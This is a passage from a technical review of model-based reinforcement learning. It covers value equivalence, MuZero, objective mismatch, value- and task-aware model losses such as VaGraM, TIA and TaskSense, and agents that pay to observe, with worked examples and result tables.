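The last model is the closest to the truth of the three wrong ones, and the only one that gives a wrong update.

States 2 and 3 both lead to state 1 with the same reward, so if a planner's estimate gives them the same value, every later estimate will too. A planner that starts with zero for every state therefore never needs to tell them apart.

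The same thing happens in a maze with a single goal, an example from *Inverting the Bellman Equation*. The best achievable value of a square is $\gamma^d$, where $d$ is the length of the shortest path to the goal, so all squares at the same distance are interchangeable. *VPFlow* (2026), a planning method built on this principle, treats such a set of states as a contour line of the value function, and a predicted state only has to lie on the correct contour.

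### More policies and functions leave fewer models

Each policy and each function is a test of the model. Adding tests can only shrink the set of acceptable models, and the true model passes every test. If the tests include all policies and all functions, only the true model is left, or none if the agent cannot represent the true one. This is because the tests then include, for each state, a function that is 1 in that state and 0 everywhere else. The function's update contains the probability of reaching that state, so a model that passes the test must have that probability right.

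A model that passes the test for two functions also passes it for every weighted sum of them, so those sums need no separate tests. Every policy is a mixture of single actions, so it is enough to test, for each action, the policy that always takes it.

Grimm and colleagues also bound how much freedom remains. Consider an environment with 10 states and 4 actions, and suppose the agent already knows the rewards. A transition model is then a table of $4 \times 10 \times 10 = 400$ probabilities in 40 rows, one row for each state and action. Each row must sum to one, which leaves $9 \times 40 = 360$ free dimensions. With $m$ independent policies and $k$ independent functions, the set of acceptable models has at most

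$$|\mathcal{S}|\,\big(|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}| - mk\big)$$

dimensions, where $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states and $|\mathcal{A}|$ the number of actions.

| Independent policies | Independent functions | Equations the model must satisfy | Most dimensions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 0 | 360 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 300 |
| 4 | 5 | 200 | 200 |
| 4 | 9 | 360 | 40 |
| 4 | 10 | 400 | 0 |

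Each combination of policy, function and state gives one equation, so four policies, five functions and ten states give $4 \times 5 \times 10 = 200$ equations on the model's 400 numbers. With ten functions, there are 400 equations, and only the true model satisfies them all. With a single policy, adding functions soon stops helping, because they carry no information about actions the policy never takes.

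The bound is also a little loose, since it does not account for the constraint that rows sum to one. With this constraint, four policies and five functions leave only 160 dimensions, unless some weighted sum of the five functions gives every state the same number. Nine functions can be enough to identify the true model when the constraint is included.

*Inverting the Bellman Equation* reverses this argument, recovering the transition model from an agent's values. In a deterministic environment with finitely many states, one generic goal is enough, because every state then has a different value. In a random environment, the guarantee needs at least as many goals as there are states, though far fewer can be enough in practice. In three versions of a small four-room maze, near-perfect recovery took 1 goal when moves were deterministic, 4 when wind disturbed them and 20 when the agent could be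 teleported. An agent that has learned a single task in which many states have the same value can therefore be wrong about the transitions in many more ways than one that has learned many tasks.

A value-equivalent model may not need to be random, even in a random environment. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan et al., 2025) proves this for one step and one value function, under continuity conditions on the states and dynamics. If a ball is equally likely to land on the left, where the value is 2, or on the right, where it is 6, a deterministic model can predict a spot in between with the average value, 4, although the ball never lands there. The proof shows only that such a model exists. Training may not find it, and a second value function might need a different spot.

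### When the better-fitting model plans worse

Given unlimited capacity and data, minimizing a forward-predictive loss leads to the true model, which is value equivalent for every policy and value function. When the model is too small to represent the environment exactly, predictive loss and value equivalence can favor different models.

Grimm and colleagues show this in the three-state example by allowing the model one adjustable number $\theta$ per action. For state 1, the model must have the form

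$$\Big(\tfrac{1-\theta}{2},\; \theta,\; \tfrac{1-\theta}{2}\Big),$$

so it always gives states 1 and 3 the same probability. *Maximum likelihood*, the usual way to fit a model of probabilities, chooses the $\theta$ under which the recorded transitions are most probable. Here that means matching the chance of state 2. The value-equivalent fit instead minimises the squared error in the updates, which here means getting the chance of state 1 as close as possible.

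| | Action a: chances of states 1, 2, 3 | Action b: chances of states 1, 2, 3 | Action the planner prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| True environment | 0.6, 0.4, 0.0 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | a |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | b |
| Value-equivalent fit | 0.5, 0.0, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | a |

The maximum-likelihood model makes action b look better, so its planner earns 6.10 from state 1 instead of 7.06. The value-equivalent model ranks the actions correctly, though it is not exact, since this form of model can't give state 1 a probability above 0.5. Its log-likelihood loss, the usual measure of a model, is infinite because it gives probability zero to a transition that happens 40 per cent of the time.

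Maximum likelihood can fail to find an exact solution even when one exists. If action a led to state 1 half the time and to state 2 otherwise, setting $\theta = 0$ would give exactly the right values, but maximum likelihood would set $\theta = 0.5$ and put the chance of state 1 at 0.25.

Grimm and colleagues then tested the idea on three small tasks. In Catch (250 states), the agent moves a paddle to intercept a falling ball. In Four Rooms (68 states), it walks to a rewarding corner, but a tenth of the time it moves in a random direction other than the one it chose. In cart-pole, it balances a pole on a moving cart. For each task they recorded one million transitions from a random policy, then fitted one model by maximum likelihood (or squared prediction error for cart-pole) and another by value equivalence. They derived a policy from each model and scored both policies in the real environment.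 They repeated each experiment 30 times.

They also limited the models' capacity on purpose. In Catch and Four Rooms, each action's transition table had to be a product of two thin tables, as if every move passed through one of $k$ intermediate classes. A full table for Catch has 62,500 entries per action, while two thin tables with $k = 20$ would have 10,000 in total. The cart-pole models were neural networks with a similar restriction on their weights.

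The value-equivalent models produced better policies throughout, and the gap was widest when capacity was smallest. Grimm and colleagues report the scores only in plots, so the gap is hard to determine exactly.

Some of these comparisons give value equivalence an advantage. In one set of experiments, the test functions were the exact values of randomly chosen policies, computed from the real environment, so the value-equivalent models had information that the maximum-likelihood models didn't. Value equivalence still did better in a second, fairer set, where the test functions came from the agent itself. They were groups of neighbouring states in the two small worlds and, for cart-pole, five randomly initialised neural networks redrawn at every training step.

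The second set also shows how to choose test functions when the right values are unknown. If an agent can only represent value functions that are weighted sums of certain features, a model that passes the tests for those features is as good for that agent as any other model, including the true one.

### Getting only the long-run values right

Ordinary value equivalence has an awkward consequence. The more policies and functions the tests include, the closer the model must come to describing everything, which is what the approach was meant to avoid. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, relaxed the condition. They compare the model and the environment after $k$ updates instead of one and let $k$ grow without limit. Since repeated updates lead to $v_\pi$ from any starting guess, the choice of functions drops out, and the condition becomes

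$$\tilde v_\pi = v_\pi \quad \text{for all } \pi \in \Pi.$$

A model is *properly value equivalent* if it gives each policy the right long-run value, even if it is wrong about the individual steps.

One illustration is a ring of states that the agent moves around without making any choices. With three states, $\gamma = 0.9$ and a reward of 1 for leaving state 1, the values of the states are 3.69, 2.99 and 3.32. In the "false ring", each state leads back to itself and pays a small constant reward.

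| State | Real next state | Real reward | False ring's next state | False ring's reward | Value in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.369 | 3.69 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0.299 | 2.99 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0.332 | 3.32 |

The false ring gives the right value for every state even though all its transitions and rewards are wrong. The false ring would fail the ordinary test with a function that is zero everywhere, because one update of that function in state 1 gives 1 in the real ring and 0.369 in the false one.

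Such a model is still good enough for planning if the condition holds for every deterministic policy, that is, every policy that always takes the same action in the same state. Each of these policies then has the same value in the model as in reality, so the best one in the model is also the best in reality. Leaving out even one policy breaks this guarantee, because that policy might be the only optimal one. If the condition holds for random policies too, the model ranks all policies in their true order, which is one of the exceptions to the theorem that imperfect models are exploitable.

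Proper value equivalence also lets a model ignore irrelevant features. If the background of an image never affects reward, the model can hold it constant at any value. Ordinary value equivalence for all functions would require the model to predict the background too.

Grimm and colleagues tested these claims in a version of Four Rooms with 104 states. They trained 120 randomly initialised models under each condition, and the finished models differed more from one another when the condition involved more updates. In one properly value-equivalent model, the agent often moved diagonally, which the real maze doesn't allow. When they restricted the models' capacity, models that only had to be right about deterministic policies produced better plans than models that also had to be right about random ones.

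The true value functions are unknown at the start of training, but Grimm and colleagues show that an agent can use its current estimate $v$ instead. If the model's $k$-step update of $v$ matches the environment's $n$-step update, the remaining error in the model is at most $(\gamma^k + \gamma^n)$ times the largest error in $v$. With the discount factor of 0.997 from their Atari experiments and $k = n = 5$, this multiplier is 1.97, so the guarantee is weak until the value estimates are good.

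### MuZero

MuZero is a DeepMind agent that plans with a learned model instead of the rules of the game. It reached a superhuman level at Go, chess and shogi, and what was then the state of the art on Atari games. It turns the observation into a list of numbers, the *latent state*, and its model predicts the next latent state and the reward for each action. It also estimates the value of each latent state and suggests promising actions. To choose a move, MuZero runs a *tree search*, which explores many possible action sequences inside the model.

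Training never compares a predicted latent state with anything. As *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (2021) describes it, MuZero learns its model simply by predicting future rewards, values and actions. In the simplified form that Grimm and colleagues analyse, which leaves out the action term, the loss for a stretch of real experience starting at time $t$ is

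$$\ell_t = \sum_{k=0}^{K} \Big[\big(V_{t+k} - v(z_t^k)\big)^2 + \big(r_{t+k} - \tilde r(z_t^k)\big)^2\Big],$$

where $z_t^k$ is the latent state after $k$ steps inside the model, $r_{t+k}$ is the real reward, and $V_{t+k}$ is a value target computed from the real rewards that followed.

The 2020 paper only suggested that MuZero was a case of value equivalence. The 2021 paper derives that a low MuZero loss implies a model that is nearly properly value equivalent for the current policy. The value term for $k = 0$ pushes the value estimates towards the real returns. The value term for $k = K$ pushes the value of the model's state after $K$ steps towards that of the real state, and the reward terms cover the rewards received on the way. Together, these terms bound the error in the policy's long-run value. The derivation assumes that the search's value estimates equal the network's and that the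 largest value error is not much bigger than the average one. It also replaces MuZero's actual losses with squared errors.

The link covers only one policy, but the planning guarantee requires every deterministic policy. To narrow this gap, Grimm and colleagues stored 128 earlier versions of MuZero's policy and value outputs and trained the model to get their values right as well. Across 57 Atari games, the modified agent scored higher on 32, lower on 21 and the same on 4 (p = 0.044). Its average score rose from 27,530 to 141,725 on *Seaquest* but fell from 53 to 25 on *Robotank*. The gain is modest and based on three training runs per game, but it is in the direction the theory predicts.

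He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, measured how close trained models come to value equivalence. They trained 30 agents on each of two simple control tasks, cart-pole and a lunar lander, and 20 on the Atari game *Breakout*. They compared the rewards the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards the real environment gave. For the agent's own policy, the error was near zero over short sequences but grew steadily with length, even within the 5 to 10 steps used in training. It was larger for action sequences the agent was unlikely to choose. On cart-pole and the lander, models from early in training were also very inaccurate when used to evaluate the better policies the same agent found later.

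This limits what the search can find. MuZero normally steers its search towards actions that its policy network already favours. When He and colleagues removed that guidance, planning with the learned model failed completely on the lander and *Breakout*, and on cart-pole it did much worse than planning with the true dynamics. Their test was harsher than MuZero's normal use, because they also replaced the value estimates at the end of each search path with random play inside the model, and paths on the lander could run to 128 steps, against 10 in training. Even so, the measurements over fewer steps show that a loss derived from value equivalence does not by itself produce a value-equivalent model. MuZero's policy network seems to keep the search where the model is reliable.

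### How much of this covers observational dropout?

Observational dropout also trains a model to be useful and allows its predictions to be wrong, but it has no value function, its model never predicts rewards, and only the policy's actions affect the score.

The mistakes that are harmless in a value-equivalent model differ from those that are harmless under observational dropout. Suppose a cart stands still in the middle of its track with the pole leaning 5 degrees to the left. The mirror image, with the pole leaning 5 degrees to the right, has the same value, so a planner that considers pushes in both directions can plan just as well if its model predicts the mirror image. Under observational dropout, the same mistake would make the policy push the wrong way and drop the pole. Conversely, when a car drives along a straight road, it gets closer to the next bend, which can change the value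 of its position. A value-equivalent model might therefore have to track the forward motion that the car-racing model ignored.

The random cart-pole models show that value equivalence is also more than some planners need. Proper value equivalence guarantees a good plan whichever policy turns out to be best, but a particular planner can succeed with a model that lacks it. In the model with a coefficient of 3 instead of the true 1, a controller with gains of −1.5 and −2 drops the pole, while in reality it keeps the pole up. The model therefore gives a working policy the wrong value, but the controller designed from that model works, which is all that Freeman and colleagues required.

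The theory also assumes that the agent always knows the state. Observational dropout deliberately breaks this assumption, so the agent must infer the state from its observations. Grimm and colleagues leave that case to future research.

Researchers could still measure how close the emergent models come to value equivalence. They could run a range of cart-pole policies inside a frozen model, score the predicted observations with the task's reward formula, and compare each policy's total with its score in the real environment. The transfer experiments tested only policies found by training inside the model.

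The Predictron, which David Silver and colleagues published in 2017, is a closer relative of MuZero. It estimates values in a process where the agent makes no choices, so there is no need to choose which policies to test. Freeman and colleagues compared it with their own method, observational dropout, and saw the same goal in both, a model that emerges from optimising something else. The Predictron learns its latent states, their dynamics and its value estimates together, over imagined sequences of varying length, and its value estimates must satisfy a Bellman equation. Observational dropout requires only that the model help a policy to learn. The method also keeps returning to the real environment, so every imagined sequence ends at a real observation.

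| | Predictron | MuZero | Observational dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| What training checks | value estimates | rewards, values and suggested actions | total real reward |
| Format of the model's state | free | free | same as an observation |
| Actions inside the model | none | those the agent took, then those the search tries | those the policy chooses |
| Use of the model | estimating values | searching for a move | replacing missing observations |

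The output of a model trained with observational dropout has the same format as an observation, so researchers can compare it directly with the real environment, as in the cell-by-cell comparison in the grid world. MuZero's latent states have to be decoded first. Freeman and colleagues also suggested combining observational dropout with the Predictron by sometimes giving the Predictron its own one-step prediction in place of a real frame.

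## How do other methods tell a model what matters?

Unlike observational dropout, most other methods compare the world model's output with real observations, but they change which errors count. Some weight each error by its effect on the agent's value estimates. Others train the model and the policy on one shared objective, or filter out irrelevant input before the model learns to predict it. All of them respond to *objective mismatch*, which Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. The problem is that engineers train the model to predict accurately and the policy to earn reward, but a more accurate model does not always lead to more reward.

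### Evidence for the mismatch

The usual practice has a theorem behind it, the simulation lemma, which Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023) discuss in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose that no reward exceeds 1 in size, and that the policy under evaluation is the one that gathered the data. The model's estimate of the policy's value is then wrong by at most

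$$\frac{\sqrt{2}\,\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the average gap between the real and the modelled probabilities of the next state (their Kullback–Leibler divergence). A perfect model therefore gives a perfect estimate. But with $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$ the bound is 1,400, and no return in such a task can exceed 100. The lemma gives little reason to prefer one imperfect model to another.

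Lambert and colleagues trained 1,000 models of cart-pole and 2,400 of the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot. They then used each model in a planner to control the simulated system, scored the model's predictions on three kinds of data, and computed the correlation between prediction score and reward.

| Data used to score the predictions | Cart-pole | Half-cheetah |
|---|---|---|
| An expert's trajectories | 0.59 | 0.07 |
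| Data an agent gathered while learning | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Samples from the whole state space | −0.06 | 0.19 |

In cart-pole, the model's accuracy along the expert's path predicted reward moderately well, but its accuracy over the whole state space did not predict reward at all. The half-cheetah results don't follow this pattern, partly because in some runs the robot failed early and could not recover.

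In a second, more direct experiment, they took a cart-pole model with which the planner earned a reward of 176 and searched for changes to its last layer, about 1 per cent of its weights, that would lower the reward without making the predictions worse. The reward fell to 98 while the prediction score slightly improved. The planned pushes differed noticeably only around one moment of the episode. Because they searched for such a model deliberately, the experiment shows that an accurate model can lead to poor planning, but not that ordinary training often produces one.

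Evidence from ordinary training came later. In *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, Cheung and He (2026) continued training a model that predicts compressed images of a block-pushing task. The first extra pass through the data cut prediction error by 32 per cent and raised planning success from 90 to 94.4 per cent. Four more passes cut the error by a further 11 per cent but raised success by only 0.2 points. Their test could not detect changes smaller than about 4 to 7 points, but success stayed flat even on starting positions that were rare in the training data, where it had begun at 80 per cent and had room to grow. *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026) describes a worse pattern on a simulated moon landing, in which prediction error keeps falling while the planner's return may peak and then collapse.

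Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, separated the effect of how large a model's errors are from the effect of which parts of the state they fall on. Their agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Six of the twelve numbers in its state affect these decisions, and the other six describe distractions. The agent succeeded in 37 per cent of episodes with a model that had noise mostly on the six relevant numbers, and in 97 per cent with a model that had noise only on the distractions, although the two models' total errors differed by 1 per cent. Across 55 models, success had a rank correlation of −0.84 with error on the relevant numbers and −0.25 with total error.

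The planner in this experiment read only the relevant numbers, so errors in the others could not have affected it. Finding out which numbers are relevant is harder. Wang and colleagues estimated relevance from a learned model, as an engineer would have to, and reported a negative result.

Lambert and colleagues ran into the same difficulty with their own remedy, which gave less weight to training data far from an expert's trajectory. It helped the planner when data were scarce, but it required knowing the expert's trajectory in advance. Keeping only data very close to that trajectory left the planner unable to recover from small deviations.

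Another response is to keep accuracy as the goal but train on longer forecasts. Brunzema, Hose and Trimpe (2026) do this in *Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning*, where models trained with multi-step losses predicted 18 dynamical systems better than models trained with the standard one-step loss. This addresses compounding error, but the model still has to predict everything.

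### Weighting errors by their effect on value

Value-aware model learning, which Farahmand and colleagues proposed in 2017, judges a prediction by the value of the predicted state. For recorded transitions $(s_i, a_i, s'_i)$ and a value function $V$, the loss is

$$\sum_i \Big( V(s'_i) - \mathbb{E}_{\hat s \sim \hat p(\cdot\mid s_i,a_i)}\big[V(\hat s)\big] \Big)^2 ,$$

where $\hat p$ is the model. In a deterministic environment, a model with zero loss is value equivalent to the real one for that $V$. A 2018 version uses the agent's current estimate as $V$.

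That value estimate causes trouble early in training. Voelcker, Liao and colleagues (2022) point out in *Value Gradient weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that an untrained model often predicts states unlike any in the data, where the value estimate is arbitrary. Some of these states happen to have the same estimated value as the real next state, so the loss treats them as correct. In a pendulum task, a small neural network trained with this loss settled on predicting states that the pendulum could never reach. When the researchers updated the value function, the loss rose rapidly and the network did not recover.

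Their own method, VaGraM, uses the value function only at next states that really occurred. It measures how steeply the estimated value changes along each number in the state, and multiplies the model's error in that number by the slope:

$$\sum_i \sum_j \left(\frac{\partial V}{\partial s_j}(s'_i)\right)^{2} \big(f_j(s_i,a_i) - s'_{i,j}\big)^2 ,$$

where $f_j$ is the model's prediction of the $j$-th number. Suppose the value changes by 10 per radian of a pole's tilt and by 0.1 per unit of some background reading. A model that is wrong by 0.1 radians and by one background unit has squared errors of 0.01 and 1, so an ordinary loss is almost entirely about the background. After weighting, the two terms are 1 and 0.01.

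VaGraM squares each term before adding them so that errors can't cancel. If the slopes are 2 and 1, a plain sum is zero for errors of 1 and −2, but also for errors of 100 and −200, so it would again allow predictions far from the data. However, squaring the terms separately also penalises some wrong predictions that would have left the value unchanged.

VaGraM gives no weight to errors at a pole's exact balance point, because the value is highest there and so its slope is zero. Freeman and colleagues believed that their cart-pole models neglected the same part of the task, but for a different reason.

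VaGraM prevents the early divergence, but its weights are only as good as the current value estimate. Voelcker and colleagues tested it on a one-legged hopping robot, using a standard algorithm that trains the policy on short simulated episodes. With the usual model of four layers of 200 units, VaGraM and ordinary training did equally well. With two layers of 64 units, ordinary training could not keep the robot upright, while VaGraM kept nearly its full score. VaGraM also did much better when the observation included 15 irrelevant numbers. With 20, both methods failed because the value function could no longer distinguish relevant numbers from irrelevant ones with the experience available. These results cover one robot and support value weighting only where the model is too small for everything it has to predict.

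A *policy-aware* loss uses the policy gradient, the direction in which training changes the policy's weights to raise the reward, instead of the value function. A model error counts if it would change that direction. According to Voelcker and colleagues, Abachi and colleagues (2020) match the gradient computed in the model to the one in the real environment, and D'Oro and colleagues (2020) reweight whole transitions without distinguishing the numbers within a state. Voelcker and colleagues found no strong results for these methods outside toy problems.

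### One objective for model and policy

Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, gave the model and the policy the same objective. The policy acts inside the model, and each step earns a modified reward:

$$\tilde r = (1-\gamma)\log r(s,a) + \log\frac{p(s'\mid s,a)}{q(s'\mid s,a)} - (1-\gamma)\log(1-\gamma),$$

where $p$ is the real environment and $q$ the model. The middle term is negative when the model makes a transition more likely than it really is. For any model and any policy, the discounted sum of these rewards is, on average, no higher than the logarithm of the policy's real expected return, as long as the task's rewards are positive. Raising the sum by changing either network therefore raises a guaranteed minimum.

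The agent doesn't know $p$, so a third network, a classifier, learns to tell real transitions from generated ones. The middle term is $\log(0.9/0.1)$, or about 2.2, if the classifier gives a transition a 90 per cent chance of being real, and about −2.2 if it gives a 10 per cent chance.

The best model under this objective is optimistic by design in a random environment. If a policy leads to two equally likely trajectories with returns of 3 and 1, the best model gives them probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. In a small grid world where random wind pushed the agent about, the learned model's wind blew towards the goal, and the agent learned faster than one with the correct model. Observational dropout does not create this incentive, since its reward always comes from the real environment.

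The guarantee requires a perfect classifier, which no agent has early in training. The classifier term also discourages the policy from trying transitions that the model can't yet predict, and a new agent needs to explore those transitions. Eysenbach and colleagues found that the term lowered performance on simulated robots. They kept it in the model's loss and dropped it from the policy's, so the model and policy no longer shared an objective in the larger experiments.

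This altered method matched a leading conventional method on three running tasks and beat it on all four tasks in a robot-manipulation benchmark. Value-aware learning and the reweighting of Lambert and colleagues both did poorly on one of those four, turning a screw. Eysenbach and colleagues think their model did better on manipulation because its predictions were more accurate. If so, these results are weak evidence for joint training. But some of the predictions were plainly unphysical. In a pushing task, the model predicted that the puck would slide towards the robot's arm before the arm touched it.

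### Filtering the input

Images contain the most irrelevant detail. Dreamer, a widely used agent, compresses each image into a short latent state, learns to predict the next state, and trains its policy on imagined episodes. Part of its loss rewards accurate reconstruction of the image. In *Learning Task Informed Abstractions*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2021) trained Dreamer to make a simulated cheetah run, using world models of half, normal and double size. On a plain background, the world model's size hardly affected the score. On a complex background, scores were much lower and rose with size, which suggests that the background took up capacity the task needed.

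Their method, TIA, trains two world models side by side. The *task model* learns to predict the reward. The *distractor model* learns a state from which a separate network can't predict the reward. Together they reconstruct the image, with a learned mask $M$ that decides how much of each pixel comes from which model:

$$\hat o = M \odot \hat o^{+} + (1-M)\odot \hat o^{-}.$$

Here $\hat o^{+}$ is the task model's image and $\hat o^{-}$ is the distractor model's. The policy receives only the task model's state. The distractor model must also reconstruct the whole image by itself, since otherwise it could meet its other training objectives without learning anything.

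TIA treats a feature as relevant if it is associated with reward, but this signal is weak at first because a random policy earns little reward. The distractor model may then take over the reconstruction and leave the task model without the information it needs. Fu and colleagues recommend starting with a strong penalty on reward information in the distractor model and slowly increasing the weight on that model's own reconstruction. On control tasks, the best settings differed between domains.

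TIA beat Dreamer on block-moving tasks, and its lead grew with the number of distracting blocks. It also beat Dreamer at controlling simulated robots with traffic videos in the background. On three of six Atari games, TIA matched or beat two agents that had no world model and had trained for twice as many steps.

Islam and Huber (2026), in *TaskSense*, filter the image before the model compresses it, so they don't need a second world model. From its previous latent state, the agent computes an 8×8 grid of attention values, one for each patch of 8×8 pixels. The program draws a random mask from these values, dims the image accordingly, and passes both image and mask to the usual network. The model then reconstructs only the dimmed image. The full loss is

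$$L = L_{\text{dyn}} + L_{\text{rec}} + 0.1\,L_{\text{sparse}} + 1.0\,L_{\text{inv}}.$$

The first term is Dreamer's usual loss on the latent dynamics, and the second is a reconstruction loss. The third penalises attention to keep the mask small. The last penalises errors in predicting the agent's action from two successive images, a task called *inverse dynamics*. Without this last term, the model could black out the image and still keep the other terms low.

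Inverse dynamics is a better early signal than reward because it works from the first step. Even random actions move the robot, and the agent always knows which action it took. But inverse dynamics identifies what the agent controls, which may not be all that matters. A driver has to watch an oncoming car even though the car's movement reveals nothing about the driver's steering. Islam and Huber acknowledge this limit.

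The experiments compared TaskSense with DreamerV3 on six tasks, with five training runs each. In the distracting version of the tasks, a new photograph appeared behind the robot at every step.

| Task | Plain: TaskSense | Plain: Dreamer | Distracting: TaskSense | Distracting: Dreamer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole swing-up | 865 | 849 | 140 | 125 |
| Cheetah run | 755 | 885 | 402 | 267 |
| Hopper hop | 221 | 266 | 1.9 | 0.7 |
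| Walker stand | 977 | 977 | 972 | 966 |
| Walker walk | 959 | 963 | 894 | 738 |
| Walker run | 474 | 724 | 531 | 286 |
| Mean | 708 | 777 | 490 | 397 |

Islam and Huber write that TaskSense matches Dreamer on plain backgrounds, but it scored a third lower than Dreamer on *walker run*. It also scored higher on that task with distractions than without, which suggests large differences between runs. With changing backgrounds, the filter clearly improved results on the cheetah and moving-walker tasks. It did not fix the poor results on cart-pole, perhaps because a thin pole covers a small part of each patch.

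An engineer can also state directly what matters. *World Models with Configurable Perception* (2026) uses a description of the task to select parts of the scene before the model learns their dynamics. With this selection, models trained only on clean scenes planned about as well among moving distractors as models trained with distractors. For language agents, *Model What Matters* (2026) supplements the reinforcement learning loss with a loss for predicting selected pieces of each observation.

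Researchers need careful controls to show that gains come from such additions. In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026), language agents kept much of their improvement even when trained to predict the wrong observations. Cheung and He likewise found that their extra loss helped no more than five additional passes of ordinary training. Islam and Huber removed the inverse-dynamics loss on two tasks and saw a large drop in score, which is better evidence that their relevance signal helps.

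### Relevance under observational dropout

| Method | What makes an error count | When the signal is poor |
|---|---|---|
| VaGraM | slope of the estimated value | value estimates are untrained, or irrelevant inputs are many |
| Mismatched No More | reward in the model, and how real a transition looks | the classifier is still inaccurate |
| TIA | whether a feature helps predict reward | reward is rare or noisy |
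| TaskSense | whether an image region reveals the agent's action | important objects don't respond to the agent |
| Observational dropout | total real reward | almost every agent fails, or real observations are plentiful |

Observational dropout doesn't rely on an estimate of relevance, which could be wrong, because only the agent's actions affect the score. Fu and colleagues object to reward prediction as a training signal because a humanoid's centre of mass may be enough to predict its reward for moving forward, while choosing its next action may require its whole pose. This objection doesn't apply to observational dropout, because a model that left out the pose would make the humanoid fall when it had to act without observations.

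The disadvantage is that each episode yields only one noisy score, whereas a 1,000-step episode of cart-pole gives VaGraM 5,000 predicted numbers to compare with real ones, each with its own weight. Early in training, when nearly all agents score badly, that score contains almost no information about the model.

Unlike in the other methods, relevance here also depends on how often the agent sees a real observation (the peek probability), because a dynamic matters only if the agent needs it before the next real observation.

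### People planning in mazes

People also seem to leave things out when they plan. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, proposed that a person picks the simplified picture of a task that maximizes the usefulness of the resulting plan minus a penalty for each element in the picture. They showed 161 people twelve mazes with seven obstacles each, and asked afterwards how aware they had been of each obstacle. People reported more awareness of the obstacles that the theory predicted they would include. Since people might just notice whatever lies near their route, the researchers also built mazes in which a decisive obstacle lay far from the best path. Another 78 people were asked which of two obstacles had been in the maze, and the theory helped to explain their answers more than any of ten alternatives, including distance-based ones.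 Memory is an indirect measure of what someone considered while planning. Ho and colleagues also left open how people find a good simplification without first working through the whole maze. Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, suggest that people begin to simulate a route, look where the simulation is heading, and add objects only as they come up.

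## When should an agent look at the world instead of trusting its model?

An agent should look when acting on its model's prediction would, on average, reduce its reward by more than looking would. Observational dropout can't follow this rule, because it chooses at random when the agent sees the real environment. It also needs a single peek probability for the whole task, and the best value in the 2019 experiments ranged from a few per cent to about half. Other researchers have let agents choose when to look and deducted reward for each look.

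### The price of a look

Outside a simulator, observations often cost money, time or energy. Bellinger, Coles and colleagues (2020), in *Active Measure Reinforcement Learning for Observation Cost Minimization*, give the example of a doctor who has to decide which tests a patient needs. Their agent maximises the *costed return*, the discounted sum of rewards minus the price of the observations:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \big(R(s_t,a_t) - C(m_t)\big)\right].$$

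Here $m_t$ indicates whether the agent looks at the world at step $t$, and $C(m_t)$ is a fixed penalty $c$ if it does and zero if it doesn't.

Suppose a robot has to make ten moves along a corridor and then turn through a door. Each move has a 2 per cent chance of failing and leaving the robot where it was, and the robot can't tell without looking. It loses 1 point for turning in the wrong place and 0.05 points for each look. After $k$ moves without a look, the chance that the predicted position is wrong is $1 - 0.98^k$, which is 4.0 per cent for two moves and 5.9 per cent for three. Looking just before the turn therefore raises the robot's expected score if its last look was at least three moves ago.

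The table compares four ways of looking, without discounting and ignoring the few extra moves that make up for a failed one.

| When the robot looks | Average number of looks | Cost of looks | Expected loss at the door | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| After every move | 10 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| At random, 12% of the time | 1.2 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Once, just before the turn | 1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |

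The best peek probability for this corridor is about 12%, and it barely improves on never looking. Most of the random looks come too early, when the robot would have kept going anyway.

More generally, let $Q(s,a)$ be the reward an agent can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. If the agent is unsure which state it is in, a look pays for itself at the next action when

$$\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\max_a Q(s,a)\Big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}_s\big[Q(s,a)\big] > c.$$

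The left side is zero whenever the same action is best in every state the agent might be in, however uncertain the agent is. This happens on the straight road in the car-racing game.

### Agents that pay to look

At every step, the agent of Bellinger and colleagues (2020) chooses an action and whether to look at the resulting state. It keeps a table with a value for each combination of these choices in each state. If it looks, it takes a penalty and adds the observed transition to a running count. If it doesn't, it draws the next state from those counts and acts as if that were the true one. The environment supplies the reward either way. The table starts with a small bonus for looking, so a new agent looks often. As the counts become reliable, the same actions earn more without looking, so the agent shifts to acting without looking.

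The first test was a chain of 11 states with a reward of 1 at the far end and a penalty of 0.05 per look. With the paper's discount factor of 0.9, the goal is worth 0.39 at the start, and the discounted penalties for looking at all ten steps total 0.33. Within 30 episodes, the agent had replaced its looks with its own estimates, and it earned a higher return after penalties than two standard methods that look at every step. But moving right is the best action everywhere in this chain, so a trained agent doesn't need to know its position. The experiment shows that an agent can learn to stop looking, but provides little evidence about whether it can learn when to look.

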